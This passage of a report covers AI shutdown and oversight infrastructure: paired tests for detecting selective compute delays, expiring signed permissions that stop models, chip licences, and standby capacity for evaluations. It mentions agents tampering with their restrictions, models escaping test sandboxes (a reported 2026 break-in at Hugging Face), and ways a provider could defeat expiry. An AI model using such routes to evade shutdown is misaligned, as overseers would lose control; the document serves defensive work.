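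Checking the results repeatedly also causes false alarms. A developer that applies the 5% threshold after each of five days has about a 14% chance of seeing a "significant" difference at least once, even if the provider has done nothing. To check results as they come in, it needs a sequential test, which uses a stricter threshold at each check so that the total risk stays at 5%. With five checks, one common version sets the threshold at about 1.6% each time.

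### How researchers caught internet providers

Some internet providers slowed particular kinds of traffic, which customers couldn't easily tell from ordinary congestion. Researchers have used paired tests to detect this for years. In *Glasnost*, Dischinger, Marcon and colleagues describe a public test they launched in March 2008. A volunteer's computer exchanged two streams of data with a test server. One stream imitated the file-sharing program BitTorrent, and the other had the same packet sizes and followed the same route but contained random bytes. If the provider slowed only the first, it was probably reacting to the content. Another version kept the content and changed the port number, which often indicates which program sent the traffic.

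In one case, chance variation made two identical streams sent one after the other differ in speed by a factor of three. Running them at the same time was even worse, because they slowed each other. Dischinger and colleagues repeated each stream several times, discarded connections that were too erratic, and reported a difference only if the best speeds differed by more than 20%. When they checked 302 tests from providers known not to slow BitTorrent, this rule gave false alarms in under 0.6% of cases. However, it missed any slowdown below 20%.

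By September 2009, 368,815 users of 5,846 internet providers had run the Glasnost test, and about 10% of them had BitTorrent traffic slowed or blocked. The share among all customers was probably lower, since people who already suspected their provider had more reason to take part. Glasnost relied on Java applets, an old browser technology, and has been unavailable since February 2017, according to MPI-SWS, the research institute that ran it.

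A later project, Wehe, uses recordings of real applications such as YouTube, Netflix and Skype. The user's phone replays a recording in its original form and with every bit inverted, in random order. The inverted version keeps the same packet sizes and timing, but the provider's equipment no longer recognises the application. According to *Wehe*, a page by M-Lab, which hosts the test and publishes its data, a result counts as a difference only if the speeds differ by more than 10% on average, a statistical test finds less than a 5% probability of such a gap by chance, and that finding holds in more than 95% of repeated checks on random parts of the data.

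Li, Akhavan Niaki and colleagues (2019), in *A Large-Scale Analysis of Deployed Traffic Differentiation Practices*, analysed 1,045,413 Wehe tests run by 126,249 users over a year. They had enough data to judge 144 internet providers and found that 30 of them, in seven countries, held at least one application to a fixed speed. Nearly all the cases involved video. They repeated the tests in their laboratory using SIM cards from the four largest US mobile companies and got consistent results.

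Li and colleagues also used the Wehe data to check whether congestion was the reason. If companies slowed video to protect a crowded network, they should have slowed it more often in the daytime and evening than overnight. Of 71 combinations of provider and application with tests from both periods, 60 showed no sign of this difference. In seven others, a smaller share of tests showed slowing during busy hours, probably because the network was sometimes already slower than the limit. A developer could make the same check by comparing the gap between its labelled and neutral jobs at busy and quiet times.

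### Why a compute customer has a harder task

A single Wehe test on a phone is unreliable, but thousands of tests of the same company and application, pooled from many users, show a clear pattern. An AI developer is one customer, and its provider may not be treating any other customer the same way. Several developers could pool their results, but they would have to tell competitors something about when and how they run evaluations. A realistic evaluation may also occupy many expensive processors for hours, whereas a Glasnost test took about six minutes of a volunteer's time.

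Internet providers' policies were also fairly easy to detect, because providers applied them automatically to large numbers of customers and mostly kept them unchanged for the year that Li and colleagues studied. Their equipment often recognised traffic by simple means. *Democratizing Measurement of Critical Mobile Infrastructure* (2026) cites an earlier study which found that many such systems only matched keywords in web traffic. A compute provider with a handful of very large customers doesn't need an automatic rule. An employee who knows a developer's release date could pick out one job to delay by hand, and might never notice a hundred test jobs labelled "safety".

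A provider may also recognise a test and give it better service. According to *The Observer Effect in Computer Networks* (2024), some internet companies have detected speed tests and prioritised them. Dischinger and colleagues worried about this, so they published their server software to let anyone run a test from a new address. They doubted that many companies would try to evade detection, because being caught would damage their reputations. A compute provider would find tests easier to recognise, because small identical jobs that arrive in pairs every two hours stand out. The developer can make its test less obvious by using real work that it needs to run anyway, in irregular sizes and at irregular times. It should avoid putting the safety label on an evaluation whose delay would matter, because a neutral name helps protect that evaluation.

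### Delays that the test cannot detect

If the provider recognises safety work by its content or pattern of use rather than its name, it will slow both copies or neither, and the test will find no gap. Similarly, Li and colleagues could not detect slowing based on internet addresses or traffic volume, because these were the same in both replays. The developer would need a further test for each feature it suspects. To test for recognition by content, for example, it could give a model dangerous biology questions in one copy and ordinary ones in the other, keeping the number of questions and the length of answers the same. If the provider slows everything in the account, only a comparison with other accounts or providers can reveal it.

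A provider could also treat every job fairly until an emergency or an important release. The developer could then infer little about that occasion from months of equal waits, because the provider's motive would have changed.

A single long wait is weak evidence of selective delay because there is almost nothing to compare it with. In one pair of jobs, the labelled copy has an even chance of being the slower one under ordinary conditions. Earlier results help somewhat. Under the same conditions, a job has a 1 in 64 chance of waiting longer than all of the 63 similar jobs before it. But a developer that runs thousands of jobs will see many such waits, and an outage could explain any of them. A long wait is still a good reason to ask the provider for an explanation, and to move the job if time is short.

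Shutdown commands are a poor fit for the paired test because real ones are rare and each must work, so drills are more useful. The developer starts a harmless model or agent, sends the command by the route it would use in an emergency, and measures the time until a monitor outside the provider's systems confirms that the activity has stopped. If 59 drills in a row succeed on time, the developer can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of commands would be late under the same conditions. This estimate doesn't account for a provider that recognises drills and handles them promptly, or for a fault that occurs only in a real crisis.

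For a real shutdown, the developer should set a time limit for confirmation in advance. If the monitor has not confirmed the stop within that limit, staff or software should treat the command as failed and use another method, without first determining whether the cause was congestion, a fault or deliberate delay.

### Unequal treatment and intent

A well-run paired test can show that the safety label made jobs slower, but not why. The developer that gave its own evaluations low priority in 2023 had no wish to obstruct safety work. A compute provider might also slow safety jobs without meaning to, through a rule that favours long bookings over short ones or a security filter that holds jobs with certain words in their names for review.

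Similar doubts arose over Kabel Deutschland, a German cable internet provider with a known policy of slowing file sharing in the evening. Dischinger and colleagues found that it also slowed ordinary web and email traffic when that traffic used port numbers associated with file sharing. They couldn't tell whether the company had left this out of its public description of the policy or had misconfigured its equipment.

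Li and colleagues found strong evidence that the US mobile company Sprint slowed Skype video calls during much of 2018. That October, a Sprint spokesperson told them that the company didn't single out Skype or any other content provider. The slowing of Skype had stopped by then or soon after, and their laboratory tests in January 2019 found none. The same tests did find Sprint slowing particular video services, which contradicted its claim that it didn't single out any content provider. The measurements couldn't show whether anyone at Sprint had decided to limit Skype, or who.

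The company under suspicion may not be causing the slowdown. Data on the internet crosses several networks, and a Wehe test covers the whole route. Shmeis, Abdullah and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Traffic Differentiation*, therefore sent traffic from two servers at once along routes that met only inside the customer's own internet provider. If both streams hit the same bottleneck, it had to be inside that provider. On four of the five mobile networks they tried, this method located the slowdown inside the provider in more than 89% of tests. An AI developer can do something similar by running the same pairs of jobs with a second compute provider. If labelled jobs are slow with both providers, the developer's own scheduler or software is the likelier cause.

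Different records support each step from a slow job to an accusation.

| Claim | Records that would support it | Who usually holds them |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled jobs waited longer | Random draws, job settings, outside timestamps and the results of every pair, including failures | Developer |
| The provider's systems caused the difference | Queue positions, priority settings, quota decisions, maintenance records and logs showing where each job ran | Mostly provider |
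| Someone intended to delay safety work | Instructions to staff, internal messages, approvals for changes in priority, and records of who looked up the customer's jobs | Provider |

The developer can collect the evidence of unequal treatment on its own and should keep all of it. Dischinger and colleagues stored the data behind every positive result in case a company challenged them, partly because earlier studies had accused internet providers of policies the providers never used. To get the provider's records, the developer needs the provider's cooperation, a contract that gives it access to logs, or a court order. It should request the records quickly and in writing, before the provider deletes them as a matter of routine.

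Timing can strengthen a suspicion that delays are deliberate. An automatic rule would be a less likely explanation if the delays began a week before a release, affected only the tests needed for that release and ended the day after a complaint. A priority change that one employee made by hand, with no engineering reason on file, would be stronger evidence. But a recurring delay is enough reason for the developer to move its next evaluation to other machines, even without proof of intent.

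## Shutdown that does not wait for the provider

Even if a developer decides quickly to stop a model, the model keeps running until the stop command arrives. A fault, a backlog or an employee of the provider can delay that command. During the AWS outage of October 2025, some stop commands sent through the control plane could have waited more than five hours.

A developer can set up a model to run only while it holds a short-lived permission, a signed file from a server outside the provider's control. To stop the model, the developer stops issuing new permissions. A lost or late message then causes a shutdown instead of preventing one. Engineers call this a dead man's switch, after the handle that a train driver must keep holding for the train to move. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, chose this design for AI chips because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to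 a chip that is shielded and disconnected from the internet. A developer whose commands are stuck in a provider's systems has much the same problem.

### From issue to confirmation

Petrie's scheme is for hardware, but a developer could build a similar one in software on rented machines:

1. **Issue.** A small supervising program on each machine sends a random number to the permission server. The server checks that the model is still meant to run, then signs and returns a permission containing that number, the machine's identity and an expiry time. The program verifies the signature and starts the model.
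2. **Renewal.** Every two minutes or so, the program sends a new random number and gets a new permission, which replaces the old one.
3. **Expiry.** If no new permission arrives, the program keeps asking until the old one runs out.
4. **Termination.** The program then ends the model's process and clears the model from the chips' memory.
5. **Confirmation.** The program sends a signed message that the model has stopped. A monitor outside the provider checks this separately, for example by sending the model a test question and watching for activity by its agents.

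The random number prevents anyone from reusing an old permission. The expiry time has to be a time of day set by the server, because a permission that was good for ten minutes from its arrival could still keep a model running after sitting in a queue for an hour.

New permissions must also replace old ones rather than add to them. For an earlier design, *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) suggested storing several unused licences on a chip so that a late renewal wouldn't interrupt its work, but warned that owners could stockpile them. Three spare ten-minute permissions would let a model run for another half-hour after the developer stopped issuing them.

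The model must not be able to tamper with the supervising program. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma and Forzani, 2026) points out that an agent with broad access to its machine may be able to change restrictions that run in the same software. The program should therefore run under an account that the agent cannot use, and the signing key should never leave the outside server.

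Terminating the model leaves the rented machines on, so the developer can restart it after a mistaken shutdown without waiting for the control plane to find new machines.

### How long the model can keep running

The design puts an upper limit on how long a model can run once the server stops renewing:

longest run after renewal ends = permission length + clock error + stopping time

If a permission lasts ten minutes, the machine's clock is half a minute slow and the program takes one minute to end, the program will stop at most 11.5 minutes after the developer decides to stop it. It takes that long when the server issued a permission just before the decision. The limit doesn't include the time the developer needs to notice a problem and decide. The developer should still send an ordinary stop command, which usually works much sooner, and rely on expiry if the command fails.

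A shorter permission stops the model sooner but makes it more vulnerable to brief network faults. The table uses the same clock error and stopping time throughout, and assumes the program tries to renew the permission well before it expires.

| Permission length | Longest run after renewal ends | Further actions by an agent that acts every ten seconds | Model survives a three-hour outage |
|---|---|---|---|
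| 1 minute | 2.5 minutes | 15 | No |
| 10 minutes | 11.5 minutes | 69 | No |
| 4 hours | 4 hours 1.5 minutes | About 1,450 | Yes |

A developer could reasonably set a limit of ten minutes or less for agents with internet access and several hours for a training run. A model in training usually can't act on the outside world, and restarting a large run is expensive.

### Shutdowns by mistake

Renewals sometimes fail for ordinary reasons, such as a lost message or a restarting server. Suppose the program can try five times before a permission runs out, and each attempt has a 1% chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the chance that all five fail is 0.01⁵, or one in ten billion. At one attempt every two minutes, a machine would stop by mistake about once in 38,000 years. In a group of 10,000 machines, one would stop by mistake about every four years.

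Failures with a shared cause are far more common than this calculation implies. If the permission server is down for three hours, about 90 attempts in a row fail on every machine, and all the models with ten-minute permissions stop. Even if that happened only once in ten years, it would stop each machine 3,800 times as often as independent failures would, so reducing the 1% failure rate would barely help.

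The developer should look for anything that could disable all renewals at once, such as an expired security certificate or a faulty update. Running copies of the permission server in several places isn't enough if they all receive the same update at the same moment. Google's checking software crashed worldwide for that reason in June 2025. The permission server also shouldn't run on the provider's machines or on any service that depends on them.

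A mistaken shutdown loses the training work done since the last saved copy and cuts off users. It may also leave an agent's task half finished, perhaps with money withdrawn from one account but not yet paid into another. The supervising program can limit the damage by acting before expiry. After three failed renewals, for example, it could alert staff, save the training run and tell agents to finish their current step without starting another.

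### A new way for the provider to stop the model

The main objection to expiring permissions is that a provider can force a shutdown by blocking renewals. The provider could already stop the model by cutting the power or the network, but blocking renewals is easier to pass off as an accident, since ten minutes of lost traffic to one address looks like a network fault. A provider that competes with the developer also has more to gain from interrupting a model than from preventing the shutdown of a runaway one.

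This trade-off is acceptable when a mistaken stop would mainly cost money and a late one could cause irreversible harm. An experimental agent with internet access fits that description, but a model that hospital staff rely on may not. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a paper on contract terms for stopping agents, cites the legal scholar Kolt's observation that shutting down an agent can be costly or impractical in high-stakes settings.

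Short permissions could also let a provider delay a safety evaluation by blocking renewals for the model being tested. If the model has no way to affect anything outside the test, the developer can give it a permission that lasts for the planned length of the evaluation. In tests of hacking ability, the model may get out, so a short permission is worth the risk of interruption. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that experimental models had left their test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026). Any program that monitors agents should have a longer permission than the agents, so that it doesn't stop before they do.

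Licence renewal is harder to block when there are several independent routes for it. For chips that lose their connection, Petrie suggests satellite links or even carrying the licences in on storage devices, which the licences would allow time for by lasting days. A dangerous agent's licence would need to expire much sooner, but extra routes would still help. A developer with its own machines in another company's building could install lines from two network companies and a satellite link. If each failed 1% of the time, independently, all three would be down together one millionth of the time.

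On rented virtual machines, all these routes would normally pass through the provider's network. Extra servers elsewhere would protect against a server failure but not against a provider that blocks renewals. The developer could send renewals through the same encrypted connections as the model's other traffic. To block renewals, the provider would then have to disrupt that traffic too, which the developer and its users would notice.

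If three servers could each renew a permission alone, the developer would have to stop all three to stop the model, and any server it couldn't reach would keep the model running. It could instead require signatures from two of three servers, each hosted by a different company. One server could then fail without causing a shutdown, and the developer would need to stop only two to shut down the model. If each server is unavailable 1% of the time, independently, fewer than two are working about 0.03% of the time. Petrie recommends shared signing for another reason: a thief with one key can't issue valid licences.

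### What the provider can still do

The 11.5-minute limit depends on the machine's clock, and the provider may influence the clock of a rented virtual machine. If the clock ran at half speed, a ten-minute permission would last twenty minutes. The permission server can detect this if each renewal request includes the machine's own time, because a clock running at half speed falls a minute behind every two minutes. It can't detect a clock that slows down after the last renewal.

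Petrie's 2024 design would have a chip compare its several internal clocks and discard the rest of its allowance if they disagreed. The provider may be able to affect every clock available to software on a rented machine. It could also pause the whole machine and resume it an hour later, leaving the model, the clock and the remaining minutes of permission unchanged. Agents are easier to protect from this than training runs, because the services an agent uses can check its permission against their own clocks and reject it once it expires, whatever the clock on the agent's machine shows.

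On an ordinary rented machine, a provider determined to keep a model running could copy it out of memory or alter the supervising program so that it never checks for expiry. Confidential computing should make both much harder, though the provider could still pause the machine. Expiring permissions are therefore a good defence against faults, backlogs and stalling, but a poor one against such a provider. Given providers' incentives, guarding against faults, backlogs and stalling is probably the right priority for most developers.

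### Other ways for the developer to stop a model

A developer has other ways to stop at least part of what a model does without sending the provider a command. These are especially important for customers of managed services, who usually can't install a supervising program.

| Route | Training | Answers to users | Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close the user gateway | Continues | Stop for everyone who connects through it | Stop if they reach the model through it |
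| Revoke agents' credentials | Continues | Continue | Lose access to services that check the credentials, but the model keeps running |
| Withhold the decryption key | Current run continues, but can't restart from an encrypted copy | Running copies continue, but new ones can't start | Running copies continue, but new ones can't start |
| Let the permission expire | Stops | Stop | Stop, except for programs they have already started elsewhere |

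The user gateway is the system through which customers' requests reach the model. Developers already use it to restrict individual customers. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to govern models in use, lists Anthropic's documented power to slow, suspend or end the access of an organisation that breaks its usage policy. Closing the gateway to everyone would be quick, provided that it doesn't run on the provider's machines. But requests from customers who use the model through a cloud company's marketplace, and from agents that the developer runs internally, may not pass through the developer's gateway.

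An agent's credentials are the passwords and digital keys that let it send email, change code or make payments. The company that issued them can revoke them without the compute provider's help or the agent's cooperation, but finding all of an agent's credentials is difficult. *Law at the Speed of AI* notes that stopping an agent may require separate action against each sub-agent it has started. The paper's scheme would derive each sub-agent's credential from its parent's. An unauthorised copy of an agent would have no such credential, so revocation would not affect it, but any business in the scheme would refuse to deal with it.

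Revoking an agent's credentials does not stop it from using services that require no credentials or that it has broken into. The model also keeps running and can look for other ways to act. Revocation is a good first step because it can prevent harm within seconds, but the developer still has to stop the model.

Withholding a decryption key works only if the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, are stored encrypted and a machine must get the key from the developer before loading them. Once loaded, the weights are in the chips' memory in usable form, and the model no longer needs the key. If the developer withdraws the key at noon, a copy loaded at 11:55 can keep running until its program ends or its machine loses power.

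Key withdrawal is more useful when combined with an expiring permission. When the permission expires, the running copies stop, and without the key nobody can restart them from storage. The supervising program must erase its own copy of the key when it clears the model from memory. Otherwise, anyone with access to the machine could use that key to reload the model.

A developer may soon have to show that its shutdown routes work, whichever ones it chooses. Reason reported that the AI Kill Switch Act, a US bill introduced in July 2026, would require developers of powerful models to maintain the ability to restrict, slow, suspend or shut down those models.

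### Licences built into chips

A permission check is harder for a provider to remove if it is part of the chip. In Petrie's 2025 design, each AI chip contains thousands of small "security blocks", each controlling a simple but essential function, such as addition or data routing. Each block has an allowance of operations, which starts at zero when the chip powers on. To add to the allowance, the block generates a random number, an outside authoriser signs a licence for that number, and the block checks the signature. The allowance falls by one with every operation the block performs. At zero, the block stops working and the chip's calculations go wrong.

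An attacker would have to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use about 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors on an Nvidia H100. Petrie acknowledges that a design flaw in the blocks could disable chips in legitimate use.

These licences limit how much work a chip can do rather than how long it can run. The example in Petrie's 2024 paper allows 10¹⁵ clock cycles, which would last nearly eight days at 1.5 billion cycles a second, and longer if the chip ran more slowly. Such a licence was designed to disable stolen or smuggled chips and suits that purpose, but it can't stop an agent within minutes. The authoriser could issue smaller allowances, but the chips would then need renewals far more often, with the same risk of mistaken shutdowns as in software.

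Chip licences also leave the provider with some control. Petrie expects licence requests to pass through the chip's owner, which in a rented data centre is usually the provider. The provider couldn't forge a licence, but it could stockpile licences or withhold them from a particular customer's machines. To counter stockpiling, Petrie proposes issuing new licences only after the chips prove that they have used the old ones. A basic licence covers everything a chip does, so a developer couldn't use it to stop one model and leave another running on the same chip. Petrie suggests that later versions might permit only particular models.

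Some proposals would slow a chip rather than stop it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a RAND scheme in which a chip drops to 1% of its normal performance when its licence expires. If an agent's speed depended only on the chip, an agent that normally acted every ten seconds would then act about once every 17 minutes. This would give staff time to respond, but the agent would still be running.

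Ma and Forzani propose finer control than shutting down a whole chip, partly because they regard a full shutdown as a single point of failure that also disrupts harmless work. In their simulations of an Nvidia A100, cutting individual memory resources to an eighth of normal reduced performance by up to 80%, and the chip settled at its new speed in well under a millisecond. But one of the two triggers they consider is a signal from an outside authority, and they accept that someone may try to block it. A provider that could delay a stop command could also delay the slowdown by holding back this signal, unless the chip slowed down automatically when signals stopped arriving.

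None of this hardware is ready. In 2024 Petrie estimated that a version delivered as a firmware update, which changes the software built into a chip, could be in use within 12 months. It would be easier to defeat than purpose-built circuits. In 2026 Ansari's review still described hardware off-switches and remote disabling as technically plausible but lacking working prototypes. Ansari cites an estimate that chips that measure and limit their own use would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. If work began at the end of 2026, such chips would be common between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Until then, as *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) notes, much of the world's computing capacity would remain outside any such system.

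Tracking is the measure that companies and lawmakers are closest to adopting. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that Nvidia will require some AI cloud companies outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence tool, which verifies which chips they have and where. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026) explains that the Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would make chipmakers track advanced chips but wouldn't let anyone switch them off. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, told MIT Technology Review that he would propose a stricter one in 2027. Infobae reported that it would require advanced chips to verify an operating licence before connecting.

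### The Compute Pause Button

The most ambitious use of chip licences would be to pause AI training worldwide. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button" that would temporarily halt training runs that use more than an agreed amount of computing. A national regulator or treaty body would give each chip a limited allowance and could refuse to renew it. Registers of chips, identity checks on cloud customers, export controls and production quotas would make it harder to train elsewhere.

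Al Ramiah and colleagues rate licensing by firmware update as easy and achievable within a year, but weak against tampering. They expect tamper-proof limits on a chip's total computation to need several years of research. Another part of the plan, "model locking", would have chips encrypt a model's weights during training, so that nobody could use the weights outside approved machines without a key from an oversight body. They estimate that model locking is one to five years away and say it would not stop the developer from misusing the model internally. They also warn that developers could evade limits on individual chips by splitting a large training run into smaller ones.

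The political obstacles may be greater than the technical ones. Al Ramiah and colleagues say they do not assume the political will or the institutions already exist. Ansari expects many countries to reject a system that lets one authority disable their chips. Sharing the decision among several governments might make it more acceptable, but Ansari considers joint control speculative, with no prototype and no settled answer to what happens when one party fails to respond.

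Even a working Pause Button would be of little use to a developer whose provider delayed a stop command. Governments would decide when to use the button, its main target would be large training runs, and chips would stop only as their allowances ran out. Petrie's basic licence doesn't distinguish between kinds of job, so a regulator that refused to renew licences in an emergency would also stop safety evaluations on the same chips, unless it made an exception for them.

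## Running evaluations and audits on other capacity

Running an evaluation requires working processors, unlike stopping a model, which a developer can do by withholding permission. If the main provider delays the work, the developer needs standby capacity, meaning computers outside that provider's control that are ready to take over safety-critical workloads. An audit job may also need this capacity when the reviewer wants to repeat a test.

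### What must be ready before the work can move

Machines at another company are of little use without the model's weights, in the exact version under test. A new model's weights may at first exist only on the main provider's machines, and any copy has to leave through that provider's network. The developer should therefore copy out each version it may want to test as soon as training produces it, without waiting for a sign of trouble.

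The test code has to move with the model. Much of it is the harness, the software that lets a model use tools and work through a task in steps. Hugging Face's policy chief Irene Solaiman said in October 2026 that a better harness could let a weaker model outperform a stronger one, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Changing the harness therefore in effect changes the test. The test questions have to move too, and often so does a second model that grades the answers, which needs its own processors.

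Credentials are easy to overlook. If the key that decrypts the standby copy is stored in the main provider's key store, or staff sign in to both sites through the main provider's identity service, one fault in that service locks the developer out of both.

The processors must be able to run the model. An Nvidia H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory, so a model with two terabytes of weights needs at least 15 of them. In practice it needs 16, which is two standard servers of eight. A standby block of 64 could run four copies of the model at once.

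Someone on duty also needs the authority to send the weights, spend the money and start the tests. If approval takes a day, a faster network connection will hardly help. The surest way to find what is missing is to rehearse a small evaluation on the standby machines with all access to the main provider switched off.

### How long the move takes

Two terabytes is 16 trillion bits, so copying it at 10 gigabits (10 billion bits) per second takes 1,600 seconds, or about 27 minutes. The actual time depends on the speed the connection reaches, which the main provider can influence.

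| Speed reached | Time to copy two terabytes |
|---|---|
| 100 gigabits per second | 2 minutes 40 seconds |
| 10 gigabits per second | 27 minutes |
| 1 gigabit per second | 4 hours 27 minutes |
| 0.1 gigabits per second | 44 hours |

Running the tests usually takes much longer than copying the model. An evaluation that needs 5,000 processor-hours takes about 10 hours on 512 processors and 78 hours on 64, if the work divides evenly and the standby processors are as fast as the originals. At half the speed, 64 processors would need 156 hours. Using 512 processors instead of 64 saves 68 hours, while upgrading the connection from 10 to 100 gigabits per second saves 24 minutes of copying time.

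Even a small block of processors can be useful. In 24 hours, 64 processors do 1,536 processor-hours of work, or 31% of this evaluation. The developer should decide in advance to run the tests whose results could block a release first.

At a hypothetical price of $3 per processor-hour, reserving 64 processors costs $1.7 million a year and reserving 512 costs $13.5 million. The larger sum is about 0.02% of Anthropic's purchase and lease commitments for the year to September 2027. A company like Anthropic can therefore protect one evaluation of this size cheaply, though a smaller developer might struggle to pay. The developer can also use the standby machines for less urgent work, as long as it can stop that work and free the machines within minutes.

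### Which failures each kind of capacity survives

Reserving extra machines with a developer's current provider protects an evaluation from other customers' demand, but the provider can still delay it. Some developers will be tempted by this option because the code, accounts and contract are already in place.

| What goes wrong | Reserved machines at the same provider | Reserved machines at a second provider | Developer's own machines in its own building |
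|---|---|---|---|
| Other customers take all the free machines | Work | Work | Work |
| One of the main provider's sites loses power | Work if they are at another site | Work | Work |
| The main provider's logins or commands fail everywhere | May work if already running | Work | Work |
| The main provider delays chosen jobs or suspends the account | Fail | Work | Work |
| The developer's own test code has a fault | Fail | Fail | Fail |

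The control plane often still has to start reserved machines before they can run a job. Reserving capacity in another region would therefore have done little to help a new job during Google's worldwide outage in June 2025, but would have been more useful during AWS's regional outage that October.

If two providers depend on the same thing, such as one network company or the developer's own login system, a failure there stops both. The second provider may also compete with the developer. Anthropic, for example, has contracts for Nvidia chips with both Microsoft and SpaceX, so it could in principle move an evaluation between them without changing the type of chip, but both companies develop their own models. Using a competitor as a standby is tolerable because both providers would have to delay the work at the same time to hold it up.

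The developer's own machines survive the most failures but are the most trouble to keep. The developer has to house, power and repair them, and a block bought for one model may have too little memory for the next. For most developers, the best choice is probably a modest block of capacity at a second provider that uses the same chips as the first.

### Why a different chip can change the result

Programs for Nvidia's chips usually rely on its CUDA software. Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips each have their own compiler, a program that translates the developer's code into instructions for the chip. General tools such as PyTorch and JAX handle many of these differences, but developers often hand-write the code for the heaviest calculations for one kind of chip, and engineers have to rewrite it for another. A developer that has never run its model on the standby chips should probably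 expect weeks of work to get it running.

Even when the code runs, the answers may differ, because computers round numbers and different chips add them in different orders. Suppose a chip keeps three significant digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100, adding the first 0.4 gives 100.4, which rounds to 100, and adding the second gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8 and then 100.8, which rounds to 101. A model does billions of such sums for every word it writes. The differences usually don't matter, but when two next words are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer depends on that word. In a long agent task, one different early step may decide whether the agent succeeds.

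Chips also differ in the number formats they support. If the original machines store weights in an 8-bit format that the standby chips don't support, the developer has to convert the weights, which slightly changes the model. Slower chips can also make a model look less dangerous than it is, because an agent given an hour to break into a practice network gets fewer attempts.

Compilers can also have faults. In September 2025, Anthropic reported that some of Claude's poor answers came from a bug in the compiler for Google's chips. The bug sometimes caused the most likely next word to be dropped when a calculation mixed two levels of precision. Anthropic's routine evaluations had not detected the decline in quality that users were reporting.

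### Checking that the standby test matches

The developer can first compare fingerprints, short codes that are calculated from a file and change if anything in it changes. Matching fingerprints show that the weights, code and questions are identical at both sites, but the weights' fingerprints won't match if the developer had to convert them. Next, it can give both copies of the model the same few hundred texts and compare the probabilities they assign to each next word. Running the texts twice on the original machines beforehand shows how much these probabilities normally vary.

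The last check compares scores, ideally with an older model well before any emergency. Suppose the older model answers the same 1,000 questions on both sets of machines. It gets 25 questions right only on the original machines and 15 right only on the standby machines, so the standby score is one percentage point lower. The 95% range for the true gap is

1 ± 1.96 × √(25 + 15) ÷ 10 ≈ 1 ± 1.2 percentage points

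which runs from 0.2 points in the standby machines' favour to 2.2 points against them. If the developer decided beforehand that a gap of up to three points would not affect its decisions, the standby machines pass. Comparing only the two total scores, without matching the questions, would give a range of about ±4 points for a model that gets 30% right, which is too wide to pass.

The whole range of plausible differences has to fit inside the limit. If the developer only had to find no significant difference, almost any machine would pass a 20-question test. A good average can also hide rare failures, like the ones Anthropic missed in 2025, so engineers should read some of the answers that changed.

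The new model also needs to be checked, because its code may have changed since the last rehearsal. If the main provider's machines finished part of the evaluation before the delay, the developer can rerun a random sample of the finished questions on the standby machines and compare the answers.

### The security cost of another copy

Each additional company that holds a model's weights gives thieves another place to steal them from. If each holder independently had a 1% chance of having them stolen in a year, adding a second holder would raise the chance of a theft from 1% to about 2%. Nobody knows the real figures. A theft is also harder to repair than a late evaluation, because the developer can postpone a release but can't recall stolen weights.

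METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared 12 companies' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and found security measures for model weights in 11 of them. In those policies, developers commit to protecting more dangerous models against more capable thieves. Keeping a model's weights at a standby site with weaker protection than the main one could break that commitment.

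It isn't always clear whether the promise covers the provider's own staff. In May 2025 Anthropic changed its Responsible Scaling Policy, its published safety commitments, to exclude "sophisticated insiders" from the thieves that its ASL-3 security level had to stop. A critic later asked whether executives at Google, Microsoft or Amazon could have the model weights extracted from their own data centres. Anthropic replied that ASL-3 protections applied in cloud environments without exceptions, and later pointed to the May change. The critic concluded that Anthropic counted providers' employees as insiders and their executives as sophisticated ones, and called that an extreme stretch of the word.

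That was the critic's reading, not Anthropic's, and Anthropic has since replaced that version of the policy, so the exchange doesn't settle what Anthropic promises now. But the definition matters for standby capacity because, if "insider" includes a provider's staff, each new provider adds people whom the developer may never have promised to keep out. A developer should say in its policy whether its protections must stop the technicians and executives of every company that holds its weights.

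The developer can reduce the risk by keeping the spare copy encrypted on its own storage, since two terabytes fits on a single drive. It would send the weights to the second provider only for tests and delete them afterwards. This adds about 27 minutes to a 10-hour evaluation but avoids leaving the weights exposed for months. While the test runs, confidential computing can make it harder for the second provider to read the weights.

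Anthropic already runs its models on several providers' machines, so another copy of a released model probably adds little risk. Copying an unreleased model is riskier because it is worth more to a thief and, before the evaluation, nobody knows how dangerous it is. For a test of hacking ability, the standby site must also isolate the model as securely as the main site does, and engineers who build a site in a hurry may leave gaps in that isolation.

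### Records that the provider cannot change

An audit is easier to move than an evaluation because its records are small. A gigabyte of logs crosses a 10-gigabit-per-second connection in less than a second, and the developer can copy the logs out continuously.

In an append-only log, each entry contains a fingerprint of the one before it. If somebody changes an entry, its fingerprint no longer matches the one stored in the next entry. Whoever runs the log could still recalculate the whole chain or cut off its end, so the developer should send every entry to a computer the provider doesn't run within a minute or so. If the entries contain dangerous test answers, the developer can send only the fingerprints and keep the full text somewhere safer.

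Signed receipts help with disputes about timing. When the developer submits a job, the provider's system would return a signed statement of what it received and when, so the provider could not later claim that the request came in six hours late. If the provider refused to issue a receipt, the developer would have only its own record of sending the request, unless an independent relay had passed the message on and kept a copy.

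A repeatable test package lets a reviewer rerun the evaluation. It contains the code, questions, settings, grading rules, original answers and the fingerprint of the weights. The reviewer also needs access to the model, and EconoTimes notes that reproducing a test may require the weights themselves.

| Record | What it proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Append-only log with an outside copy | Nobody changed the entries after the copy was made | Whether the entries were true and complete when written |
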